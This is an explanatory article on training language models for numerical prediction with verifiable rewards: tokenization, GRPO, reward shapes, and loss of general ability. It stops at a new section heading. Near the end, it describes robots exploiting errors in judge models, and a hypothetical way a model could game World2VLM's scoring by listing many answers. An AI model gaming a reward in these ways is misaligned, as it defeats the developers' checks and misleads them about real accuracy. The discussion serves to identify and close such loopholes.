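# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for numerical tasks, and the loss of general ability in language models

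## How a language model is trained to give a number that can be checked

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Developers can train it further to answer with a number, such as tomorrow's electricity price, a laboratory measurement or the probability of an election result. Once the true value is recorded, another program can score the answer without a human judge. This allows developers to use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which they usually combine with an older method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

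The combination often improves the model at the chosen task, but researchers disagree about how it affects the model's other abilities. Some hold that reinforcement learning preserves general ability and that supervised training reduces it. Others find that either method can reduce it, depending on the training recipe, the data and the starting model. Most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) trained on mathematics. Few studies of numerical prediction also test general ability.

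### From a week of prices to a score

On a wholesale electricity market, each hour of the day has its own price. In *CastFlow*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the next 24 hourly prices in five markets from the previous seven days of prices (168 in total). The model was also trained on five other forecasting tasks. Besides the price history, the prompt contains forecasts of demand or generation available at the time, some diagnostics of the recent series, and a draft forecast from conventional forecasting models. The model then writes some reasoning and a list of 24 numbers.

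A small program called a parser then extracts the list of prices from the model's text, and a second program makes the task verifiable by comparing the list with the prices that the market recorded. In this system, an answer that the parser cannot read receives a reward of −1, and an empty or short list receives −0.8. A list that is too long is also penalized, so 30 prices instead of 24 receive −0.65. Only a list of the right length is scored for accuracy. The program never scores the reasoning, and Pan and colleagues note that their reward does not check whether the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its numbers.

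Three measures of accuracy come up repeatedly:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values, so a few large misses can dominate it.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in the units of the quantity itself.
- Rank correlation measures whether the predictions put the cases in the right order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (the same order), however far off the values are.

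The choice between MAE and MSE can change how forecasters rank. On the Belgian market, Chronos beats iTransformer on MAE (9.63 against 11.25) but loses to it on MSE (625.88 against 606.71). The trained system had the lowest errors of the 22 methods that Pan and colleagues compared, with an MAE of 9.60 and an MSE of 546.87. The square root of that MSE is about 23, well over twice the MAE, so the system's errors must have been very large in a minority of hours.

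### How a model writes a number

A language model writes in tokens, the fragments of text that make up its vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Model families split numbers into tokens differently. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 use one token per digit, so they need three steps to write 578, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have a single token for it, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026). Llama 3.1 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, according to *IGC* (2025). It splits 12345 into 123 and 45, so the first token stands for 123 hundreds.

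A number's token does not itself indicate the number's size. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of values it learns from the contexts in which the token appears. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often the token 153 would have to appear before a model could tell how 153 differs from 154.

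How a number is split into tokens also changes what the model has to learn. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition and varied the split separately in the question and in the answer. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably however the question was split, and models that had to produce the whole sum as one token did not. The contrast is less clear among the best versions of each model, where the digit-by-digit ones got 100% and 98.6% of sums right and the others got 98.9% and 85.3%. The models also wrote the units digit first, which suits addition, whereas a price forecast normally starts with the largest digit, where a mistake causes the largest error.

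This makes it harder to compare results across model families, because Qwen and Llama models may be solving somewhat different problems when they write the same number. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared models across such schemes without reporting it.

### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, and trains it to reproduce that answer. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the reference:

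$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_{<i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a token given the preceding tokens. Suppose the reference answer is 578 and the model writes one digit at a time. It assigns the 5 a probability of 0.5, then the 7 a probability of 0.4, then the 8 a probability of 0.25. The whole answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so the loss is about 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss.

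The formula ignores numerical distance. If the true value is 100, then 101 and 200 each differ from it by one token, whether each token is a digit or a whole number. Chen, Tang and colleagues use this example in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) to argue for a reward based on the finished number.

Reference answers come from people or from another model. In the electricity example, Grok 4, a much larger model, wrote several candidate answers for each training case, and Pan and colleagues used forecasting error to choose among the valid ones. The small model therefore learned to imitate a good forecast and its reasoning, though that forecast could still be fairly far from the recorded prices.

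RLVR drops the reference text. The model writes its own answers, and a program scores them. Each complete answer sampled in this way is a rollout. Training then maximizes the expected score:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is whatever the checking program returns. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) allows the reward to be any real number, so it can also be higher for closer answers. The second term is an optional penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model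 as it was when reinforcement learning began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and setting $\beta = 0$ removes it.

SFT requires a full written answer for the model to copy, while RLVR requires only the true value and a checker, and it rewards any line of reasoning that ends in the right number. But RLVR has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good answer, whereas SFT can push the model toward text it would rarely produce on its own. This is one reason RLVR typically starts from a model already trained with SFT.

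Training methods also differ in whose text the model learns from. On-policy data is text that the model in training produced itself, while off-policy data comes from people or another model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares two training runs that differ only in how fresh the data is. Both runs trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers only, but in one the answers came from the model as it was at the start, and in the other from the model as it currently stood. The two runs performed about equally early on, when the two sources barely differed, but the run with fresh answers did clearly better later. In practice, on-policy is a matter of degree, since most systems train on rollouts that are at least slightly out of date.

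### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward for a given prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average.

Take a question with one right answer and a group of eight rollouts. Two are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.43. The advantage of each rollout is its distance from the mean in units of that standard deviation:

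$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, in the reasoning as well as the final number. The update then makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely.

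The size of the push depends on how rare correct rollouts are in the group. If only one of the eight had been correct, it would have received +2.65 and the others −0.38. If seven had been correct, each would have received +0.38 and the incorrect one −2.65. When all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant that filters out such groups.

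*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO as the same operation, in which training changes the log-probability of some text and a coefficient sets the size and direction of the change. In SFT, the text comes from the reference data and the coefficient is always 1, so training only raises the probability of that text. In GRPO, the text comes from the model and the coefficient can be negative, so training also lowers the probability of the model's failures.

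The full objective adds a safety catch. A token in a rollout with advantage $A$ contributes

$$\begin{cases} A\,\min(\rho,\ 1+\varepsilon) - \beta K & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ A\,\max(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon) - \beta K & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and $K$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token. Training maximizes the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. The ratio matters when a developer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for example, the clip removes any further gain from raising the probability of a token in a good rollout once that probability is 20% higher than it was at sampling. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so the ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect.

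Developers set the KL penalty very differently. Its coefficient, $\beta$, was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and zero in the electricity system. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves the penalty out, and *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration. The usual per-token estimate of the divergence is $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. Differentiating this estimate shows that the penalty adds $\beta(u-1)$ to the token's gradient coefficient. If a token has become twice as likely as in the reference model, $u$ is 0.5, and with $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty contributes −0.02, which is tiny next to an advantage of +1.73. The penalty can still add up, because it doesn't cancel on wording that right and wrong rollouts share, whereas their advantages largely do.

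### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. It applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, sampling 64 answers per question on about 144,000 questions. The resulting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from a separately trained reward model rather than directly from a checker, but that model's training data came from a rule that judged correctness.

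*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024 for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. Earlier work had already trained models on mathematics by matching answers. For word problems, the function in *Tulu 3* took the last number in the model's answer and compared it with the correct one. A match earned 10 points, and any other answer earned none. The training used PPO, not GRPO, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%. The model's average over the whole test suite rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. In the trial runs, models that moved further from their starting point in KL divergence typically had lower average scores, though one set of runs showed the opposite.

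In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with rule-based checking at scale. They trained a large base model without SFT, using rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to the original base model for long. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, the developers therefore added SFT before and between rounds of reinforcement learning. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Hu, Gu and colleagues credit R1 with making SFT followed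 by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

### Why a forecast differs from a mathematics answer

RLVR began with mathematics problems that have numerical answers. The program that checks a forecast looks almost identical to the one used for those problems, but it compares the model's number with the observed outcome instead of the problem's known answer.

In school mathematics, 41 and 4,000 are both simply wrong if the answer is 42, but a price forecast of 41 is excellent when the market settles at 42. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else ignores how close the forecast was. With GRPO, it also gives the model little to learn from. If a rollout has a 1% chance of matching the recorded value exactly, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no match, and the model learns nothing from those groups. For 24 prices in a row, the chance of an exact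 match is practically nil. Chen and colleagues accordingly contrast the sparse right-or-wrong rewards of most RLVR work with a dense reward for numbers, which gives different predictions different scores.

The number a forecast is checked against may be noisy. Unlike the answer to a sum, a recorded price is one of several outcomes that could have happened. If the price in a given hour is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the best single forecast by squared error is 50, with an expected error of 100, compared with 200 for a forecast of 60. Yet whenever the price turns out to be 60, a rollout that guessed 60 gets a higher advantage than one that guessed 50. This noise averages out only over many such hours. The best forecast also depends on the error measure, since under absolute error every forecast from 40 to 60 does equally well on average.

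A wrong answer is also harder to interpret in forecasting. In mathematics it means that the model made a mistake, but in forecasting it may instead mean that nothing in the available data pointed to what happened. One of Pan and colleagues' example windows has an abrupt plunge that their system captured poorly both before and after training.

### Four meanings of "narrowing"

Researchers who say that training has narrowed a model may mean any of four results, and a model can show one without the others. Each involves a comparison with the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

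Forgetting is a fall in performance on tasks the model could do before. *DeepSeekMath* describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained first on code and then on mathematics. During the mathematics stage, its scores on two programming tests fell from 25.0% to 12.2% and from 40.0% to 17.0%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, to 36.2%. A model can therefore forget one skill while it improves at others. The mathematics stage used 150 billion tokens of text, far more than typical fine-tuning, so the size of the loss doesn't indicate how much forgetting RLVR causes.

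Transfer is a change in performance, for better or worse, on tasks outside the training domain. Without transfer, the model improves only on the tasks it practised and keeps its other abilities. For example, the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model scored 83.9% on a programming test both before and after RLVR, while its score on word problems rose by more than three points. R1-Zero's poor writing is harder to classify. DeepSeek-AI attributed it to training only on reasoning tasks, but determining whether the model lost the skill or never acquired it requires a comparison with the base model on the same writing tasks.

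Coverage (Pass@N) is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. It can fall while average accuracy stays the same. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems half the time will almost certainly solve both if it gets eight attempts at each. If training makes the model always solve one and never the other, its average accuracy is still 50%, but its coverage falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Hu and colleagues cite work in which RLVR-trained models beat the base model on the first attempt, but the base model catches up when both get many attempts.

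Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A forecaster who gives a 90% range for tomorrow's noon price should find the price inside it on nine days out of ten. Training can worsen calibration even as it reduces errors. A pointwise reward depends only on the distance between one predicted number and the true value. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses a small worked case to illustrate how rollouts tend to concentrate near the target under such a reward. If the rollouts are closer together than the real uncertainty justifies, a 90% range drawn from them will miss the noon price more often than one day in ten.

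## Rewarding closeness to the true value

A forecast is useful if it is close to the true value, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scores the number one token at a time. A model can therefore improve its token score while its forecasts get worse. Some researchers have tried to fix this by adding a distance penalty to the token-level loss. Others use reinforcement learning to score the complete number.

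### What the token score misses

The standard SFT loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the true value is 500 and the model gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.6, the loss for that digit is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 falls on 4 or on 9. But a three-digit number starting with 4 is off by at most 100, while one starting with 9 is off by at least 400. Chen and colleagues describe cross-entropy as treating digits as unordered categories.

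The loss also doesn't depend on place value, so a given probability on the wrong digit adds the same loss in the hundreds place as in the units place. Scientific notation makes this worse because some tokens hold the exponent, and an exponent of 3 instead of 2 makes the number ten times too large.

A less obvious problem is that SFT trains the model to predict each digit only from the correct digits before it. If the true value is 500 and the model has already written a 4, the best it can do is continue with 99. SFT does not train it to do this, because in the training example the second digit always follows a 5.

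### Penalties for distant digits

Number token loss (NTL) adds a penalty for probability on digits far from the correct one. In the version that Chen and colleagues call NTL-WAS, the penalty is the expected distance between the correct digit and the digit the model would write:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{j} p_t^j\,\left|V(\omega_t)-V(j)\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of digits, $\omega_t$ is the correct digit at position $t$, $V(j)$ is the value of digit $j$, and $p_t^j$ is the probability that the model gives that digit at position $t$. Another version, NTL-MSE, averages the digits that the model might write and squares the distance from that average to the correct digit. If the correct digit is 5 and the model gives 1 and 9 a probability of one half each, the average is 5, so the penalty is zero even though the model never writes a 5. NTL-WAS gives a penalty of 4 in the same case.

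DIST² changes the target instead. Ordinary SFT has a target probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. DIST² spreads the target over all digits in proportion to $\exp(-d/T)$, where $d$ is the distance from the correct digit and $T$ sets the width of the spread. With $T = 1$ and a correct digit of 5, the target is about 0.47 for 5, 0.17 each for 4 and 6, and 0.003 for 0. Training reduces the KL divergence between this target and the model's own probabilities.

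Both methods add a term to cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.3 for NTL and 0.1 for DIST² in Chen and colleagues' experiments. These terms make the loss reflect the order of the digits, so for a true value of 500, a first digit of 4 now gets a smaller penalty than a 9. But the loss still penalizes a digit that is off by one equally in every place, and the model still isn't trained to continue after a mistake.

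### GenRe²: one reward for the finished number

Chen and colleagues' method, GenRe² (Generative Reinforced Regressor), treats writing a number as a series of decisions. At each step, the state is the input plus the digits so far, and the action is the choice of the next digit. Each choice leads to only one new state, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The reward is zero at every step except the last.

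In binary, for example, 6 is 110. After writing 1 and 1, the model can write 0 and finish with 6, or write 1 and finish with 7. Only then does a program convert the digits into a number $\hat y$ and compare it with the true value $y$:

$$R = -\left(\psi(\hat y)-\psi(y)\right)^2$$

The developer chooses the rescaling function $\psi$. For tabular data, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean of the training values and divide by their standard deviation, so an error of one standard deviation gets a reward of −1 in every dataset. Because the program scores the whole number, a mistake in a leading digit lowers the reward more than one in the last digit. Because the model samples its own digits, it also learns how best to continue after a wrong one.

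They tried two algorithms for the update. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of its group. ReMax compares it with the reward of the model's greedy answer, the number it produces by picking the most probable token at every step. Suppose the true value is 6, $\psi$ leaves numbers unchanged, and the greedy answer is 5, which has a reward of −1. Under ReMax, a rollout of 6 has a reward of 0 and an advantage of +1, while a rollout of 2 has a reward of −16 and an advantage of −15.

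As in most work on language models, reinforcement learning started from a model already trained with cross-entropy. For the tables, though, Chen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with no pretraining on text. Each network read a row of numbers and wrote eight binary digits, enough for 256 values. After 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy, each method ran for another 100 passes.

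### Results on tables and on code

The main test covered 100 regression tasks from the TALENT benchmark. For each case, the model wrote 128 numbers, and the final prediction was either their median or their mean. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Training after cross-entropy | R², median of samples | R², mean of samples |
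|---|---|---|
| None | 0.612 | 0.637 |
| NTL-WAS | 0.613 | 0.639 |
| NTL-MSE | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| DIST² | 0.610 | 0.468 |
| GenRe² with GRPO | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| GenRe² with ReMax | 0.646 | 0.651 |

ReMax improved both figures modestly. With the mean, it also cut the root mean squared error by about 3%. GRPO improved results with the median but made them slightly worse with the mean. More conventional networks reached 0.571 when they output a single number directly and 0.617 when they output a histogram over 256 bins.

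Binary digits put NTL and DIST² at a disadvantage. Two different binary digits are always one apart, so a penalty for distance between digits adds almost nothing. DIST² also sets a target probability of 27% for the wrong binary digit, even in the leading place, which may explain why averaging the samples hurt it so much. However, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other bases up to 10, and ReMax still had the highest R² at every one. GRPO fell below its starting model at base 10, mainly because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which the next section examines.

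The other test used something closer to a language model, an existing model that reads program code and writes a number in scientific notation. Chen and colleagues trained only the part that writes. One dataset mainly concerned the peak memory use of Python programs, and the other the running time of code for graphics processors. On the memory dataset, ReMax raised the rank correlation from 0.935 to 0.967 and R² from 0.009 to 0.083. On the running-time dataset, it raised the rank correlation from 0.536 to 0.598, while R² stayed at about zero. The model could put programs in roughly the right order, but by R² its numbers were hardly better than guessing the same value every time.

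More training with cross-entropy lowered R² on the running-time data to −225, although the rank correlation rose slightly, to 0.555. That combination suggests a few enormous errors, like those a wrong exponent produces. DIST² ended with an R² of about −264,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that tuning on one dataset made the model forget some of its broader skill at predicting numbers, and that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. This hypothesis is based on one trained model per method, and it concerns regression from code, not general language ability.

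### Why the answers bunch together

GenRe² also made the models' answers less varied. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by more than half during training on the tables. Chen and colleagues then let each model write several numbers and kept whichever was closest to the truth. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the starting model with one attempt, but the starting model overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with the token-level methods did not fall behind in this way.

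The algebra of squared error shows why this happens. For a given input, the expected squared error of a sampled answer splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y-y)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-\mathbb{E}[y]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Training cannot change the variance of the outcome, $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, but it can move the average answer closer to the average outcome and shrink the variance of the model's answers. Any spread in the answers lowers the expected reward, even if it accurately reflects the uncertainty.

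In the previous section's example, the price in a given hour is equally likely to be 40 or 60. A model that answers 40 half the time and 60 half the time matches these probabilities, but its expected squared error is 200, compared with 100 for a model that always answers 50. The reward therefore pushes the model toward always answering 50.

Averaging many samples also removes most of the spread, without further training. This helps explain why the gain from reinforcement learning looks small when every model gets 128 samples per case. The gain matters more to a user who can draw only one sample per case.

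### Shapes of reward

Negative squared error is one of many rewards that can be computed from a prediction's error. If the model could know the true value, predicting it would maximize any sensible reward. The choice of reward matters because it determines which errors receive different scores and which prediction has the highest expected reward when the outcome is uncertain.

A tolerance band relaxes the exact-match reward by giving 1 for any answer close enough to the true value. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that estimate values from charts without printed numbers. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 2% of the true value, because people's estimates in their trial stayed within that margin.

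For training, they replaced the band with a reward that depends on the relative error $d = |\hat y - y|/|y|$:

$$r = \begin{cases} \left(1-\dfrac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 & \text{if } d<0.02 \\ 0 & \text{if } d\ge 0.02\end{cases}$$

This curve is steepest for small errors, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as gentle there. An error of 0.5% cuts the reward to 0.56, and an error of 1% cuts it to 0.25. The formula also fails when the true value is zero, and becomes extremely strict when the true value is just above zero. That would be a serious drawback for electricity prices, which can be zero or negative.

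Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, used a reward with no cut-off. Their model watches video of a robot and estimates its progress on a task, on a scale from −100 to 100. The accuracy reward decays exponentially with the absolute error:

$$r = \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{\tau}\right)$$

The maximum, $\alpha$, is 1.5 in their system, and $\tau$ sets how fast the reward falls. In *World2VLM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer how far a camera moved between two images. Their accuracy score gives full credit for errors of up to 0.5 meters, then falls linearly to zero at 5 meters and stays there for larger errors.

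The next table compares these shapes for a true value of 50. The exponential reward has a maximum of 1 and an invented $\tau$ of 5.

| Reward | Answer 50 | 50.5 | 51 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Band of 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic in relative error | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit to 0.5, none from 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
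| Negative squared error | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −25 | −900 |

A reward with a cut-off works only if the model already gets close some of the time, because a group in which every rollout falls outside the limit gives GRPO no signal about accuracy. In the chart study, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 3,400 training questions that the model could answer after SFT, but not consistently. Their ablation varied the training stages, not the reward, so it does not show how much the shape of the reward curve contributed. Exponential decay and squared error can give different rewards to answers of 55 and 80, so they can guide a model that is still far off.

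When the true value is uncertain, a bounded reward can favor one of the possible values over their average. If a price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, a reward that decays exponentially with the error, with $\tau = 5$, gives an answer of 50 only 0.14. An answer of 60 earns 1 half the time and 0.02 the other half, or 0.51 on average. Answering 60 earns more on average than answering 50 for every value of $\tau$. The model therefore does best by answering with one of the two prices, which is unhelpful if the user needs the average.

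### A bonus for beating a draft forecast

In CastFlow, the electricity system from the previous section, the model receives a draft forecast from conventional methods and tries to improve on it. Pan and colleagues therefore built a reward with two terms, one for accuracy and one for improvement over the draft:

$$R = R_{\text{abs}}(L) + \mathrm{clip}\left(5\cdot\frac{L_{\text{base}}-L}{\nu},\ -0.5,\ 0.5\right)$$

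$L$ is the mean squared error of the model's forecast over all the hours in question, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is that of the draft. The clip keeps the improvement term between −0.5 and 0.5. The accuracy term is

$$R_{\text{abs}}(L) = \begin{cases} 1-0.9\sin\left(\dfrac{\pi L}{2\gamma}\right) & \text{if } L\le\gamma \\[2ex] 0.3\exp\left(-\dfrac{L\ln 3}{\gamma}\right) & \text{if } L>\gamma\end{cases}$$

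It is 1 for a perfect forecast, falls to 0.1 when the error equals $\gamma$, and approaches zero as the error grows further. The developers set the scales $\gamma$ and $\nu$ separately for each dataset.

Suppose both scales are 10 and the draft has an error of 6:

- A forecast with an error of 4 earns 0.47 for accuracy. Its improvement term would be 5 × 2/10 = 1, which the clip reduces to 0.5, for a total of about 0.97.
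- A forecast with an error of 6 only matches the draft. It earns 0.27 for accuracy and nothing for improvement.
- A forecast with an error of 8 earns 0.14 for accuracy and loses 0.5 for being worse than the draft, for a total of about −0.36.

In practice, the improvement term is close to a yes-or-no bonus for beating the draft, because it reaches its limit as soon as the two errors differ by a tenth of $\nu$. On the Belgian market, $\gamma$ is 800 and $\nu$ is 10, so a difference of 1 is enough. Suppose the draft's error there is 547, about the trained system's own average. Cutting the error to 546 earns the whole bonus of 0.5. Cutting it by a further 99 adds only about 0.1, all from the accuracy term.

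This makes small, safe changes attractive. Pan and colleagues show that if the draft is too low by $e$ and the model raises it by $\Delta$, the squared error changes by $\Delta^2 - 2e\Delta$. With a draft of 50 and a true price of 60, raising the draft by 2 changes the squared error by 4 − 40 = −36, while raising it by 25 changes it by 625 − 500 = +125. A small correction reduces the error if it is in the right direction, but a large one must also be roughly the right size.

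Pan and colleagues compared the combined reward with each of its terms alone and with an accuracy reward based on mean absolute error (MAE). The table gives the mean squared error after training.

| Dataset | Accuracy only | Improvement only | Both terms | Accuracy, based on MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian electricity price | 549.38 | 551.78 | 546.87 | 552.55 |
| German electricity price | 201.54 | 202.85 | 200.47 | 205.13 |
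| Solar power | 17.26 | 17.07 | 16.90 | 17.19 |
| Transformer oil temperature | 8.09 | 8.10 | 8.00 | 8.02 |

The combined reward has the lowest error on all four datasets, but the gap between the best and worst reward is only 1% to 2.3%. Each result is a single figure without an error range, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating similarly small margins in their main comparison as significant. The MAE-based reward does not produce the lowest MAE on any dataset, and it produces the highest on the German market.

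Other parts of the system mattered far more. When Pan and colleagues removed the draft forecast, the error on the Belgian market rose from 546.87 to 697.35 (28%). Their experiment gives little reason to expect much improvement from adjusting the shape of a reward that already tracks accuracy, at least when a good draft accounts for most of the forecast's accuracy.

### Unreadable answers

In CastFlow, even a terrible forecast in the right format gets a reward slightly above −0.5, while unreadable answers and lists of the wrong length always get less than −0.5, so the model can never gain by breaking the format. A list with one price too many, for example, gets −0.525.

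A reward with no lower limit can easily break that ordering. Suppose an unreadable answer gets −1 and a readable one gets its negative squared error, measured in standard deviations. Whenever the expected error is more than one standard deviation, the model gets a higher reward for writing nonsense than for trying. Exponential decay avoids this problem because it never goes below zero. Schroeder and colleagues give zero to an unreadable answer and up to 0.5 for the correct format, on top of the reward for accuracy.

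The size of the format reward matters mostly early in training. In the chart study, a response in the correct template earns 1 regardless of the number it gives, and accuracy adds at most 1 more. While some rollouts still break the template, much of the training signal concerns format. Once all rollouts follow it, they earn the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

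For a camera movement in a single direction, *World2VLM* splits the reward further into 0.10 for a readable answer, 0.35 for the right type of movement, and up to 0.55 for the distance. If the camera moved forward 4.3 meters, an answer of 3.3 meters forward earns 0.94. An answer of 4.3 meters to the left earns only 0.10, because the distance earns no credit unless the direction is right. Zhang and colleagues also give the minimum reward to any response longer than 200 characters, to discourage long reasoning that never reaches a clear answer.

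### Outliers and the choice of scale

One very bad rollout can hide the differences among good ones. Suppose a group of eight contains four rollouts that miss by 1, three that miss by 2, and one that misses by several thousand because the model wrote two extra digits. Under squared error, GRPO gives all seven reasonable rollouts an advantage of about +0.38 and the bad one about −2.65, the same as if the reward had only marked the seven right and the other wrong.

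Setting a minimum reward restores the differences. Chen and colleagues used a minimum of −50 in their tests on program code. With that minimum, the rollouts in the example that miss by 1 get +0.46, and those that miss by 2 get +0.27.

They also changed the scale for measuring misses, converting each value to its rank in the training data and then to the matching point on a bell curve. Memory use and running time have a few extreme values, and dividing by the standard deviation would have left those far from the rest. The conversion keeps extreme cases from dominating the reward, but it also hides how large a miss in the extreme range is. This fits their results, where the models ordered programs well and still had an R² near zero.

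Scoring the whole number reduces wildly wrong answers but does not eliminate them. In a further test on the tables, the models wrote numbers in a form of scientific notation with no fixed upper limit. ReMax raised R² for the median of the samples from about −2.5 billion before reinforcement learning to 0.61. For the mean of the samples, which a single extreme answer can ruin, R² was hugely negative before and after reinforcement learning. It became positive only when Chen and colleagues filtered out the outliers.

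Multiplying every reward by the same constant has no effect in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. A scale inside a curved reward does have an effect, because it determines where the curve bends. Pan and colleagues set $\gamma$ between 3.5 and 3,000, depending on the dataset, or roughly 1.4 to 3 times the error that the trained system eventually reached.

The scale can even change which forecast is best. If the price is equally likely to be 40 or 60 and only CastFlow's accuracy term is used, then with $\gamma$ at 800, an answer of 50 earns 0.82 and an answer of 60 averages 0.68. With $\gamma$ at 100, an answer of 50 earns 0.10 and an answer of 60 averages 0.50. A scale that is too small therefore rewards guessing one of the possible prices more than forecasting their average.

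### How a model can game a numerical reward

Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward, including behavior the developer did not intend. Schroeder and colleagues describe how robots that learn from the judgments of general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro quickly find movements that the judging model mistakes for success. The accuracy of SOLE-R1's progress estimates is therefore very important, because they serve as the robot's reward and the robot can exploit any consistent error. When Schroeder and colleagues left realistic failed attempts out of the training data, robots exploited the model's mistakes more often.

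A program that compares a number with a recorded value is much harder to fool, because it doesn't have to interpret images. Loopholes are more likely to be in the rules around the comparison. In *World2VLM*, the program collects every movement in a response and gives credit for the best match. The camera moves at most 6 meters in a step, and an error of up to 0.5 meters earns full credit. A response that lists forward movements of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 meters would therefore earn full credit for any forward movement, and its length of about 150 characters is well under the limit of 200.

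This loophole is inferred from the scoring rule, not from an observed failure. The model starts from SFT examples that contain one answer each, so it may never write such a list. Reading only the final answer, or rejecting any response with more than one, would close the loophole with almost no extra effort.

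## Rewarding honest uncertainty

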